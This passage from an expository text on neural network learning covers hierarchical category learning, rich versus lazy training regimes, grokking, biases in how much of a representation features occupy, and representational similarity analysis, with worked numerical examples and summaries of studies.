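In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, learn broad distinctions before fine ones. They used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to combine the classes into three groups: 522 kinds of artifact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others. They counted a prediction as correct at this level if the predicted class belonged to the right group, even if the class itself was wrong.

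Three groups are easier to guess than 1,000 classes, so the researchers also made three random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 sweeps through the data, but took 64 sweeps to do so on the random groups. Three other networks also learned the WordNet groups early. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection whose 100 classes come sorted into 20 superclasses, also learned those superclasses faster than random groups of the same sizes.

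The comparison with random groups rules out group size as the explanation, but it does not show that the similarity came from the targets. With one-hot targets, the correct outputs for two kinds of animal are as different as those for an animal and a vehicle. The broad groups must therefore come from the images, since many animals share visible features such as fur and eyes. This is the case of correlated inputs, which can favour a broad distinction even when the outputs share no properties.

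The hidden patterns in ResNet-50 also changed in a way that fits this explanation. The correlation between their distances and WordNet distances rose rapidly during the first five sweeps, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then declined. In the four-item example, the canary and the salmon remain relatively close at the end because their targets overlap. One-hot targets do not overlap, so they do not keep an image classifier's patterns for related classes close together once it can tell those classes apart.

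### Evidence from language models

Next-word prediction is closer to the four-item example, because related words often share likely continuations. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together more than distant ones. Word2vec, an earlier method for representing words as vectors, in effect uses the strongest modes of a table of such co-occurrences, and adding dimensions adds finer distinctions. Ordinary text may therefore have the kind of structure the theory requires. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the theory to next-word prediction and reports that broader categories form faster.

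The most direct evidence about the order of learning comes from a transformer trained on an artificial language. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), the model learned a grammar with three levels of word category, and the researchers saved it every 1,000 training steps. Its word vectors first clustered by the broadest categories, when neither of the lower levels was visible. The researchers judged the clusters from plots of the vectors compressed to two dimensions, which could have hidden weak fine structure.

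Evidence from natural language is less clear. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) finds that GPT-2 distinguishes classes of verbs early and learns about individual verbs more gradually. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could identify 35 WordNet categories from the readout weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model. All 35 became identifiable within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and 33 made their largest gains between steps 128 and 1,000. This result shows that the categories appear early, but not whether broad ones appear before fine ones.

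Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested the final arrangement of patterns that Saxe and colleagues predict. They invented eight entities, arranged them in a three-level tree, and gave each branching point two properties shared by all the entities below it. They then continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about these entities. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the models had no earlier associations with them.

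After this training, cluster analysis recovered the whole tree from the hidden patterns of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and nearly the whole tree from those of Pythia-160M. Before it, the analysis did not recover the tree from either model. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties, the models no longer extended a new property more strongly to an entity's close relatives than to its distant ones. Shared properties in the training text can therefore produce hierarchical similarity in a transformer, as they do in the linear network. But the cluster analysis compared the models only before and after training on the new facts, so it does not show whether the broad branches formed first.

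The effect of model size is unsettled. In their experiment, Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models given the same data generalised less along the tree. They suggest that these models memorised the individual facts quickly, leaving less pressure to use what the entities had in common. By contrast, *LECAT* (2026) finds that larger models, but not smaller ones, better learn categories that are strongly associated with a feature in the training text. That result is a correlation across uncontrolled text, so other differences between the categories could explain it.

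It is also unclear how much of this order comes from the networks and how much from the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. It cautions that networks may only favour the most frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may happen to be common. Rogers and McClelland could separate frequency from coherence by comparing "is yellow" with "has wings", but such clean comparisons are rare in natural text.

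## The effect of the initial weights

The hidden patterns for two inputs with the same target merge only if the starting weights are small enough, and a linear network learns its modes in clear stages only under similar conditions. With larger starting weights, a network can learn the same outputs while its hidden patterns barely change.

### Rich and lazy training

A network with one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit shows why. The input is 1, so the hidden activity equals the first weight, p. The readout weight is q. The output is pq minus the product of the two starting weights, so it is zero before training. The target is 1. Both weights start at the same value, and gradient descent keeps them equal.

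If both weights start at 10, their product has to rise from 100 to 101. Both end at about 10.05, so the hidden activity changes by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.1, the product has to rise from 0.01 to 1.01. Both end at about 1.005, so the hidden activity grows tenfold.

Training is lazy when the hidden patterns stay near their initial arrangement, as they do with the large weights, and rich when they change substantially to fit the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a more exact definition. They compare the network with its linearisation, a simplified model in which each weight affects the output at a fixed rate, set by the starting weights. Training is lazy if gradient descent takes the network and its linearisation along nearly the same path until training stops. For squared error, this happens when

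κ = (distance of the starting outputs from the targets) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope is the rate at which the outputs change with the weights, and the curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. To correct the outputs, the weights have to move by roughly the distance divided by the slope. That movement changes the slope, and κ is the size of this change relative to the slope. In the example, κ is 1/(2p²) at the starting weights, which is 0.005 for weights of 10 and 50 for weights of 0.1. A small κ guarantees lazy training, but training can also be lazy when κ is large.

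The linearised model has a constant neural tangent kernel, so a change in the kernel is a sign of rich training. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) measures this change as one minus the cosine similarity between the initial kernel and a later one. The value is about 0 for lazy training and moves towards 1 for richer training, with no sharp boundary between the regimes.

### Scale, balance and width

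"Large initial weights" can mean that the weights are large overall or that they are larger in some layers than in others. The width of the network also affects which regime it trains in.

The overall scale of the initial weights determines how strongly the output responds to a small change in them. In a two-layer linear or rectified linear network without biases, multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by 100. Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying the output directly has the same effect, as long as the starting output stays near zero. Almost any model with adjustable weights, even a small one, can therefore train lazily.

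The balance between incoming and readout weights can change the regime even if the starting output is the same. In the one-unit example, as for the modes of a linear network, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so p² − q² stays constant for small steps. If the incoming weight p starts at 0.01 and the readout weight q at 10, and their product has to rise from 0.1 to 1.1, p grows elevenfold while q hardly changes. If the starting values are swapped, q grows elevenfold and the hidden activity hardly changes. Kunin and colleagues call a start with larger readout weights upstream, because the earlier layer learns faster, and a start with larger incoming weights downstream.

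Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve this case exactly for two-layer linear networks with many units. They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A positive λ means larger readout weights, and training leaves λ unchanged. After training, a mode with singular value s contributes to the similarity between hidden patterns in proportion to √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2. For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, this gives:

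| λ | Layer with larger weights | Cosine, canary and salmon | Cosine, canary and oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Incoming | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0 | Neither | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | Readout | 0.65 | 0.32 |

All three networks produce the same outputs. With large incoming weights, the hidden patterns for the four one-hot items stay almost equally different from one another. With large readout weights, the hidden patterns are small but reflect the categories even more clearly than in the balanced network.

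A network can be called lazy because its kernel barely changes or because its hidden patterns don't take on the structure of the task, and the two usually occur together. If a linear network has equal numbers of input, hidden and output units, a large λ of either sign keeps its kernel almost constant. All the modes then grow at the same relative rate, so the network does not learn broad distinctions first. Yet when λ is positive, the hidden patterns still take on the structure of the task. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. They also taught trained networks a new property of one item and tested whether the networks extended it to related items. The networks did so when λ was zero or positive, but not when it was negative.

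In a network of rectified linear units, the direction of a unit's incoming weights determines which inputs turn it on. If those weights are small and the readout weights are large, a slight adjustment to the incoming weights can change their direction. This changes the set of inputs the unit responds to, and the kernel changes as a result. Kunin and colleagues therefore find that such upstream starts can speed up rich learning in nonlinear networks, whereas in linear networks only balanced starts produce it quickly. A downstream start can make a nonlinear network lazy even when the overall scale is small.

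Training becomes lazier as a network gets wider, because each hidden unit has to change less to produce the same change in the output. Suppose each of m hidden units adds about 1 to the output, with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √m, so a common choice is to multiply the sum by 1/√m, which keeps the starting output about the same size at any width. But during training, the contributions can all shift in the same direction. To change the output by 1, each contribution, before scaling, then has to change by only 0.1 if there are 100 units, and by 0.01 if there are 10,000.

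If the multiplier is 1/m instead of 1/√m, each contribution has to change by about 1 at any width. Chizat and colleagues tried both multipliers on networks that learned to imitate a smaller network. With 1/√m, the error on new inputs grew as they widened the imitating network, while with 1/m it stayed fairly close to zero. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) also stresses that infinite width does not by itself make training lazy.

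### One task, two hidden arrangements

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, show how the two regimes affect hidden patterns in a task where the relevant feature depends on context. The network receives a 5-by-5-pixel image of a blurred blob in one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Two other input units signal the context. The target depends only on the horizontal position in one context and only on the vertical position in the other.

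The network had 100 rectified linear hidden units and one output unit. Flesch and colleagues varied the scale of the weights into the hidden layer from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting. The networks at both extremes learned the task, but their hidden layers differed:

| | Scale 0.01 (rich) | Scale 3 (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of patterns in each context | Stretched along the relevant position, compressed along the irrelevant one | Grid of both positions |
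| Dimensions needed for 95% of the variation | 6 | 9 |
| Dimensions needed to keep full accuracy | 3 | 8 |

The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster. The rich networks coped better with random noise added to the inputs.

In the lazy networks, the grid comes from similarities between the images. In the rich networks, two blobs at the same horizontal position but different heights produce nearly the same hidden pattern when only horizontal position matters, but clearly different patterns when height matters. The directions of the two relevant features are at right angles.

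The context units make this possible. In the rich networks, their weights to many hidden units had opposite signs, so up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. These units received mainly the feature that was relevant in that context. When Flesch and colleagues silenced them, accuracy fell to about 70%, but silencing the units that responded regardless of context did not reduce accuracy.

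Flesch and colleagues varied the starting scale of the weights into the hidden layer but kept that of the readout weights fixed. The small-scale networks therefore also had relatively larger readout weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of scale from that of the balance between the layers.

van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiment in a network with five layers and hyperbolic tangent units, using 30 horizontal and 30 vertical positions. Their two-point theory predicts the collapse at small starting weights, because blobs that differ only in the irrelevant position share a target. A plot of the hidden patterns showed the collapse with small weights and the full grids with large ones. Hyperbolic tangent units do not switch off for all negative inputs, as rectified linear units do, so the collapse does not depend on that kind of switching.

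### Comparison with human brains

Flesch and colleagues gave 32 people a similar task with pictures of trees that varied in leaf and branch density. The colour of a frame indicated one of two gardens. Leaf density determined which trees would grow in one garden, and branch density determined which would grow in the other. Participants learned from rewards which trees to plant, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 88%.

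The researchers then measured the participants' brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging. They used representational similarity analysis, which compared the distances between activity patterns with the distances that several possible arrangements would produce. In three regions of the frontal and parietal cortex, the best match was an arrangement that kept only the relevant feature in each context, as in the rich networks. In early visual cortex, the best match was an arrangement based on branch density, whether or not density was relevant.

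Participants whose frontal and parietal patterns better fitted the collapsed arrangement also tended to ignore the irrelevant feature when making decisions. The correlations were modest, between 0.27 and 0.38. Two monkeys had performed an equivalent task. Recordings from one showed a similar arrangement, while the other's neurons mostly reflected a single feature.

The match with the rich networks is incomplete. A rich code should have fewer dimensions, but the frontal and parietal patterns needed 15 to 19 to account for 95% of their variation, compared with 9 in early visual cortex. Two dimensions were enough to detect the collapsed arrangement, so much of the remaining variation may have been noise or unrelated to the task. The scans also took place only after training, so they do not show how the arrangement formed.

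The results do not imply that brains start with weak connections. Flesch and colleagues found that a network that started in the lazy regime also developed the rich arrangement when they added a penalty on large weights. They describe the starting scale as a way to produce different hidden geometries, not as a model of the connections between neurons.

### Grokking

A network can also pass from one regime to the other during training. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic problems quickly learned their training examples but did poorly on new ones. Much later in training, the networks suddenly began to answer the new problems correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

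Hidden patterns keep changing after training accuracy is perfect because an answer can count as correct before its error reaches zero, and gradient descent keeps changing the weights to reduce the remaining error. Weight decay, if the training includes it, keeps changing the weights even after the error reaches zero.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the network first fits the training examples lazily, using the features its initial weights provide. These features fit the training examples but generalise badly. The hidden layer then slowly develops features that suit the task, and performance on new examples improves.

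They tested this with a two-layer network that had to learn

y = ½(β·x)²

where x is a list of D random inputs and β is a fixed direction. Only the part of x that lies along β matters. A lazy network cannot turn its hidden units towards β, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to D². For a network that can turn them, the number grows only in proportion to D. With 100 inputs, D² is 10,000, so there is a wide range of training set sizes for which only the rich solution generalises.

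On this account, grokking occurs only if the network's initial features suit the task poorly and the network starts in the lazy regime. The training set must also be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that errors on training and new examples fall together. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay before generalisation by multiplying the network's output by a larger number, and removed the delay by using a small enough one. The multiplier also controlled the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular (wrap-around) addition.

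Other explanations of grokking focus on the size of the weights. Liu and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights can control grokking. Varma and colleagues proposed that weight decay gradually shifts the network from relying on a part that memorises to relying on a part that generalises, because the generalising part can produce the same outputs with smaller weights. Thilak and colleagues instead attributed grokking to instabilities in optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

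Kumar and colleagues found grokking in networks trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, even though the weights grew overall, so none of the three explanations can cover every case. Large starting weights could still matter because they make training lazy, which would explain Liu and colleagues' result. Kumar and colleagues supported this idea by producing the same delay when they shrank the targets and left the starting weights unchanged.

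Despite these counterexamples, weight decay may still matter where it is present. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase that moves towards the rich one. It also cites earlier work in which the transition came much later and was less sharp without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts the lazy-to-rich description but describes the causal role of weight size as unresolved.

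Balance also affects the delay before grokking. Kunin and colleagues sharply reduced this delay in a one-layer transformer by shrinking only the initial weights that encode its input symbols, which are less than 6% of all its weights. They also found an exact solution for how a linear network with one hidden unit learns. From a strongly downstream start, the readout weight quickly fits the targets as well as the hidden unit's initial direction allows. The incoming weights then turn slowly towards the right direction, and doubling the imbalance roughly doubles the time this takes. Unlike in grokking, the network cannot fit all its training examples until the turn is complete, so this solution explains the slow change in the hidden layer but not the early perfect training accuracy.

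### The regime of practical networks

Chizat and colleagues compared ordinary and lazy training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They widened two standard image networks and made them lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10 million:

| Network | Ordinary training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

These are accuracies on new images. Two earlier methods with fixed features, which learn no hidden representation, reached 82.3% and 84.2%. The lazy networks also classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so part of the gap comes from slow optimisation rather than poor features. A lazy network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4%, still well below the ordinary networks.

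The results show that lazy training does not explain the accuracy of these image networks. Commonly used starting weights do lead to the lazy regime if every layer is wide enough, but Chizat and colleagues concluded that networks that perform well are far from that limit. Researchers have since developed scaling rules that avoid the lazy regime. One of them, maximal update parametrisation, adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that training changes the hidden activities by a similar amount however wide the network is.

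Evidence for language models is less direct. In the experiment with invented entities, the hidden patterns of a one-billion-parameter model developed a hierarchy they had lacked before further training. Completely lazy training would not have done this, but the model started from trained weights, so the result does not show which regime its original training was in. A direct test requires both the network's random starting weights and its trained weights, and developers of closed models publish neither.

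## Why some features take up more of the representation than others

In the rich regime, training reshapes the hidden patterns to fit the task. Many tasks require several outputs, and a single hidden layer then has to represent the information for all of them. One feature can account for ten times as much of the variation in the hidden patterns as another, even when the corresponding outputs are equally important and the network gets both right every time.

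### Variance explained, decoding and use

A feature here is a property of the input that matters for the task, such as whether the first input is on. The variance explained by a feature is the share of the variation in hidden patterns that its value predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

hᵢ is the hidden pattern for input i, h̄ is the average pattern, and ĥᵢ is the best guess at the pattern from the feature alone. If the feature is either on or off, the best guess is the average pattern of all inputs with the same value. R² is 1 if the feature determines the pattern completely and 0 if it does not help at all.

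This differs from whether one can decode the feature, which means recovering its value from the hidden pattern, usually with a linear classifier. It also differs from whether the network uses the feature, which means that changing that part of the pattern changes the output. Suppose a layer has three units, each carrying one of three independent features that are on for half the inputs. The network has an output for A and an output for B, but none for C:

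| Feature | Activity of its unit | Variance explained | Readout weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or −3 | 64% | 1/3 | 1 or −1 |
| B | 1 or −1 | 7% | 1 | 1 or −1 |
| C | 2 or −2 | 29% | 0 | none |

A decoder can recover all three features perfectly. C explains four times as much variance as B, even though the network uses B and not C. A and B affect the output equally because the readout weights make up for the difference in activity, but in activation space, two inputs that differ only in A are 6 apart, while two that differ only in B are 2 apart.

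### Simplicity bias

Networks often rely on a simple feature when a complex one would work as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020. Each image in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and each image in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. The 2026 paper reports that examining only the networks' top-ranking components shows that they do pick up the photographs, so the outputs alone may understate what networks learn.

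Networks can rely more on a simple feature than on a complex one that predicts the label better. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks to predict a label from an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one based on XOR. When the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy one only 80%, the networks still relied more on the easy one. Decoders could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

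How easily a feature could be decoded from an untrained network was a good indication of whether training would favour it over other features. In image networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode before training, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the class perfectly, training favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training.

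The amount of training data can change which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule plus corrections where the rule falls short. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut gives the shorter description (600 bits against 1,100), but with 10,000 examples the complex rule does (2,000 bits against 5,100). On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks followed the predicted path from simple to complex features.

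In all these experiments, the features compete to predict the same label, so a network may represent one feature weakly because it can predict the label without that feature. Removing this competition requires giving each feature its own output.

### Two features learned perfectly

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks with four hidden layers on lists of 32 binary inputs (64 according to the appendix). They trained one output to compute an easy feature, the value of a single input, and the other to compute a hard feature, the sum of four other inputs modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on. The remaining inputs were random noise.

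The hard feature is difficult to learn because knowing any one, two or three of its inputs gives no information about the answer. *Position* reviews evidence that networks learn differences in averages first, then relationships between pairs of variables, and only later relationships among larger groups of variables.

The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but both outputs ended up perfectly accurate on new inputs. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

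The main experiments copied the easy feature's input onto four units to match the hard feature's four inputs. Using a single unit instead narrowed the gap slightly but did not remove it.

The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and it grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. Lampinen and colleagues measured both features against the total variance at the end of training, so this growth means the patterns for the easy feature's two values moved further apart. In the 64-unit last hidden layer of the network they examined, the units that came to carry the most information about the hard feature had earlier carried the most about the easy one, and their response to the easy feature grew as they learned the hard one. A possible explanation is that larger weights into a shared unit amplify everything that passes through it.

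To check that the networks used both features, Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the average hidden patterns with each feature on and off, then added multiples of that difference to the hidden patterns. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input without affecting its answer about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the hidden pattern, as it would for B in the three-unit example.

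### Learning order

The network learns the easy feature first, so that feature might take up more of the representation because it was learned earlier, not because it is simpler. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one.

The order in which a network learns features accounts for part of the gap between how much variance the easy and hard features explain. When the hard feature was trained first, it initially explained more variance, but the easy feature soon overtook it. The final gap was narrower than when both were trained together, though still substantial. Training the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

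### Two ways to build exclusive-or

The rest of the gap depends on how a network can compute a hard feature. XOR, the sum of two inputs modulo 2, is the smallest case. Two hidden units can compute it in at least two ways. In the first, one unit computes AND (both inputs are on), the other computes OR (at least one is on), and the output is OR minus AND. In the second, each unit detects when a different input is on alone, and the output is the sum of the two units.

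| Input | XOR | Hidden pattern (AND, OR) | Hidden pattern (only first, only second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network gives 01 and 10 the same pattern and keeps 00 and 11 apart, while the second does the reverse. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one set of patterns into the other. Hermann and Lampinen pointed out that the two tables of distances are negatively correlated, although both networks compute the same function. With ordinary distances, the correlation is −0.79. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that trained networks still look somewhat alike on such tasks because a large hidden layer will probably contain some units of each kind.

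In both networks, the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance. In the first network, the average patterns for XOR on and off are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The other two-thirds comes from the distance between the patterns for 00 and 11 in the first network, and between those for 01 and 10 in the second. By contrast, an easy feature explains all the variance of a single unit that copies it.

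Measuring only how much variance a hard feature's value explains can miss much of the activity used to compute it. To include this activity, Lampinen and colleagues gave each combination of the feature's inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. XOR has four combinations, and the sum of four inputs has 16. In either network above, the four XOR labels would explain all the variance.

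The gap was still large on this broader measure when the networks learned both features together. When they learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. Both causes are therefore needed to explain the gap.

However, the broader measure can overstate how much of the representation the hard feature takes up. It counts any trace of the four inputs, including traces that don't help compute the answer, and in an untrained network these traces already explain more variance than the easy feature does. It also misses activity that mixes the hard feature's inputs with other inputs. In general, a network could use information that no simple analysis would find, as computation on encrypted data shows.

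### Prevalence and position

How often a feature occurs also affects how much of the representation it takes up. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features. One easy and one hard feature were each present in half the examples, and the other two were each present in 10%. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rare features explained less of the variance in the representation than common features of equal difficulty.

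Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to learning order, because a common feature in effect receives more training updates, so the network learns it sooner. But the measure is also biased towards common features. If a feature is on for a share p of the inputs, the variance it accounts for is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the average hidden patterns with the feature on and off. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if that distance were the same for both, a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as a common one.

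When a network reports several features one after another, their order can affect how much of the representation each takes up. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to read a string of letters and report eight features of it in sequence. The networks had an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the answers. In the decoder's last layer, features reported earlier generally explained more variance. The order of the features was random in each of the 128 datasets, so the effect does not come from easier features tending to come first. Order made little difference in the encoder.

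Features with more possible values also took up more of the representation. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained much more of the decoder's variance than whether it was singular or plural. Each possible value has its own output unit, so the network has to separate the hidden patterns in more ways when a feature has many values.

### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

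In networks like those of the first experiment, the gap appeared with two activation functions and every optimiser tested, as long as training did not use dropout, a method that switches off random units at each step. Deeper networks tended to have larger gaps, while width had little effect. Smaller starting weights also made the gap somewhat larger, which suggests that it is not caused by lazy training.

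With dropout, the result depended on the optimiser. The easy feature still took up more of the representation under plain gradient descent, but the hard one took up slightly more under Adam at moderate dropout rates. This reversal appeared only at the very end of training. When accuracy on the hard feature was between 90% and 95%, the easy feature still took up more.

In other architectures, the feature with the largest share was not always the simplest:

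| Network and task | Part of the network | Features explaining the most variance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, one object | Final pooling layer | Colour |
| ResNet, one object | Final pooling layer | Shape |
| ResNet, one object to classify and two to ignore | Final pooling layer | Colour and texture |
| Transformer, strings of nested brackets | Encoder | Maximum depth of nesting |
| Transformer, strings of nested brackets | Decoder | Type of the first bracket |

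ResNets are the clearest exception to the tendency for features learned earlier to take up more of the representation. These networks have residual connections, which carry activity forward past some of the layers. Like the other convolutional networks, they learned colour first and shape last, but shape ended up with the largest share.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections favour features that combine information from a large part of the input, such as shape or nesting depth. Residual connections cannot be the whole explanation, however. Adding them to the simpler networks did not reverse those networks' preference, and adding two irrelevant objects to the images removed the preference for shape.

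### Whether the difference is a bias

The word "bias" implies that the two features should have had equal shares. Lampinen and colleagues gave the features equal roles in one sense, because each feature contributes to exactly one output once the network has computed it. But the hard feature takes more steps to compute, and one could count those steps as part of its role. In their 2025 paper, they discuss the objection that the unequal shares reflect real differences in what the network computes and have real consequences, such as how large a disturbance it takes to change each answer.

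They sympathize with this view but argue that the shares, whatever they are called, lead to biased conclusions. Many methods use variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which the hidden patterns vary most. In the first experiment, the two leading directions separated the inputs only by the easy feature, and the hard feature first appeared in the third. Comparisons between networks have the same weakness.

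The objection is stronger for the extra distinctions in the XOR networks than for the effect of training order. The two XOR networks need those distinctions to get the answer from two units, so that part of the variance reflects real computation. In a deeper network, though, the intermediate steps could take place in earlier layers, and the last hidden layer would need to represent only the answer. The effect of training order is harder to attribute to a difference in what the network computes, because networks that learned the same two features in different orders gave them different shares of the variance.

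Unequal shares of the representation can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden activations of a network that had learned both an easy feature and a harder one. The new label depended equally on the two features, but when both predicted it well, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

### Larger models

All these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activity of the last hidden layer, rather than choosing features in advance. They scored a feature as complex if linear decoders could recover it only from late layers. Simple features included the colours of sky and grass, and complex ones included whiskers and insect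 legs.

The more complex a feature was, the later in training it tended to become decodable, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. After the first of 90 passes through the data, the features with the most influence on the network's decisions were no simpler than the rest, but by the end of training, simple features had the most influence. The most influential features themselves also became simpler over time, because the network came to compute them in earlier layers.

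Fel and colleagues measured a feature's influence by its average contribution to the score for a class, which depends on the feature's activity and its readout weights. Their results are therefore about how much the network uses a feature, which may differ from the feature's share of the variance. In the three-unit example, A and B would have equal influence.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about prevalence. The study examined factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, the researchers tested whether one linear transformation could replace the model's own computation of the second item from the first. They scored each transformation by how often they could use it to edit the hidden pattern for one item so that the model gave another item's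 answer.

Merullo and colleagues' score for how well a linear transformation captured a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the relation's paired items appeared together in the training text. The average score for a relation was usually above 0.9 once its pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The score does not measure the share of variance a relation takes up, and because the text was not altered experimentally, the correlation does not prove that frequency was the cause. But in the two OLMo models, which could be followed through training, the same thresholds held early and late, so the score tracked how often the pairs had appeared rather than when they appeared.

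## Comparing the hidden layers of different networks

Researchers who compare two trained networks usually want to know whether their hidden layers represent the same inputs in the same way. Comparing the layers unit by unit doesn't work, because units in the same position can have different roles in the two networks. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent ways, and the random starting weights determine which ordering training reaches.

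Even the best reordering of units would not always make two networks match, since one network may represent a property in a single unit while another spreads it over many. In a linear network, rotating all the hidden patterns and adjusting the readout weights to match leaves the output unchanged. For example, if two items have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), a rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both items, but the patterns are still 1.41 apart. The two networks may also have different numbers of units, in which case some units have no counterpart.

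Matching units is harder when one of the systems is a brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and no unit in a model corresponds to a voxel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, identified this matching problem as an obstacle to testing computational models against brain activity. Their method, usually called RSA, avoids the problem by comparing distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves.

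### Correlating two tables of distances

RSA starts by giving both systems the same inputs and recording the pattern that each input produces. It then calculates the distance between every pair of patterns within each system, and finally correlates the two lists of distances. With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries, whatever the number of units. For four items, the lists might look like this:

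| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 5 |
| A and D | 4 | 6 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 |
| B and D | 4 | 6 |
| C and D | 1 | 2 |

The average distance is 3 in the first network and 4.33 in the second. Multiplying the two deviations from average for each pair and adding the results gives 14. The squared deviations add up to 12 in the first network and 17.33 in the second, so the correlation is

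14 / √(12 × 17.33) ≈ 0.97

Both networks put A near B and C near D, and the correlation mostly reflects this shared grouping. The second network also puts D farther than C from A and B, which the first does not.

The result depends on which distance and which type of correlation researchers choose. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.87 for the same lists because it treats the steps from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 6 as equal. Many studies replace ordinary distance with correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units. This ignores each pattern's average activity and overall strength, so two inputs that barely activate a layer can appear far apart even if their weak patterns differ only by noise.

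### Centred kernel alignment

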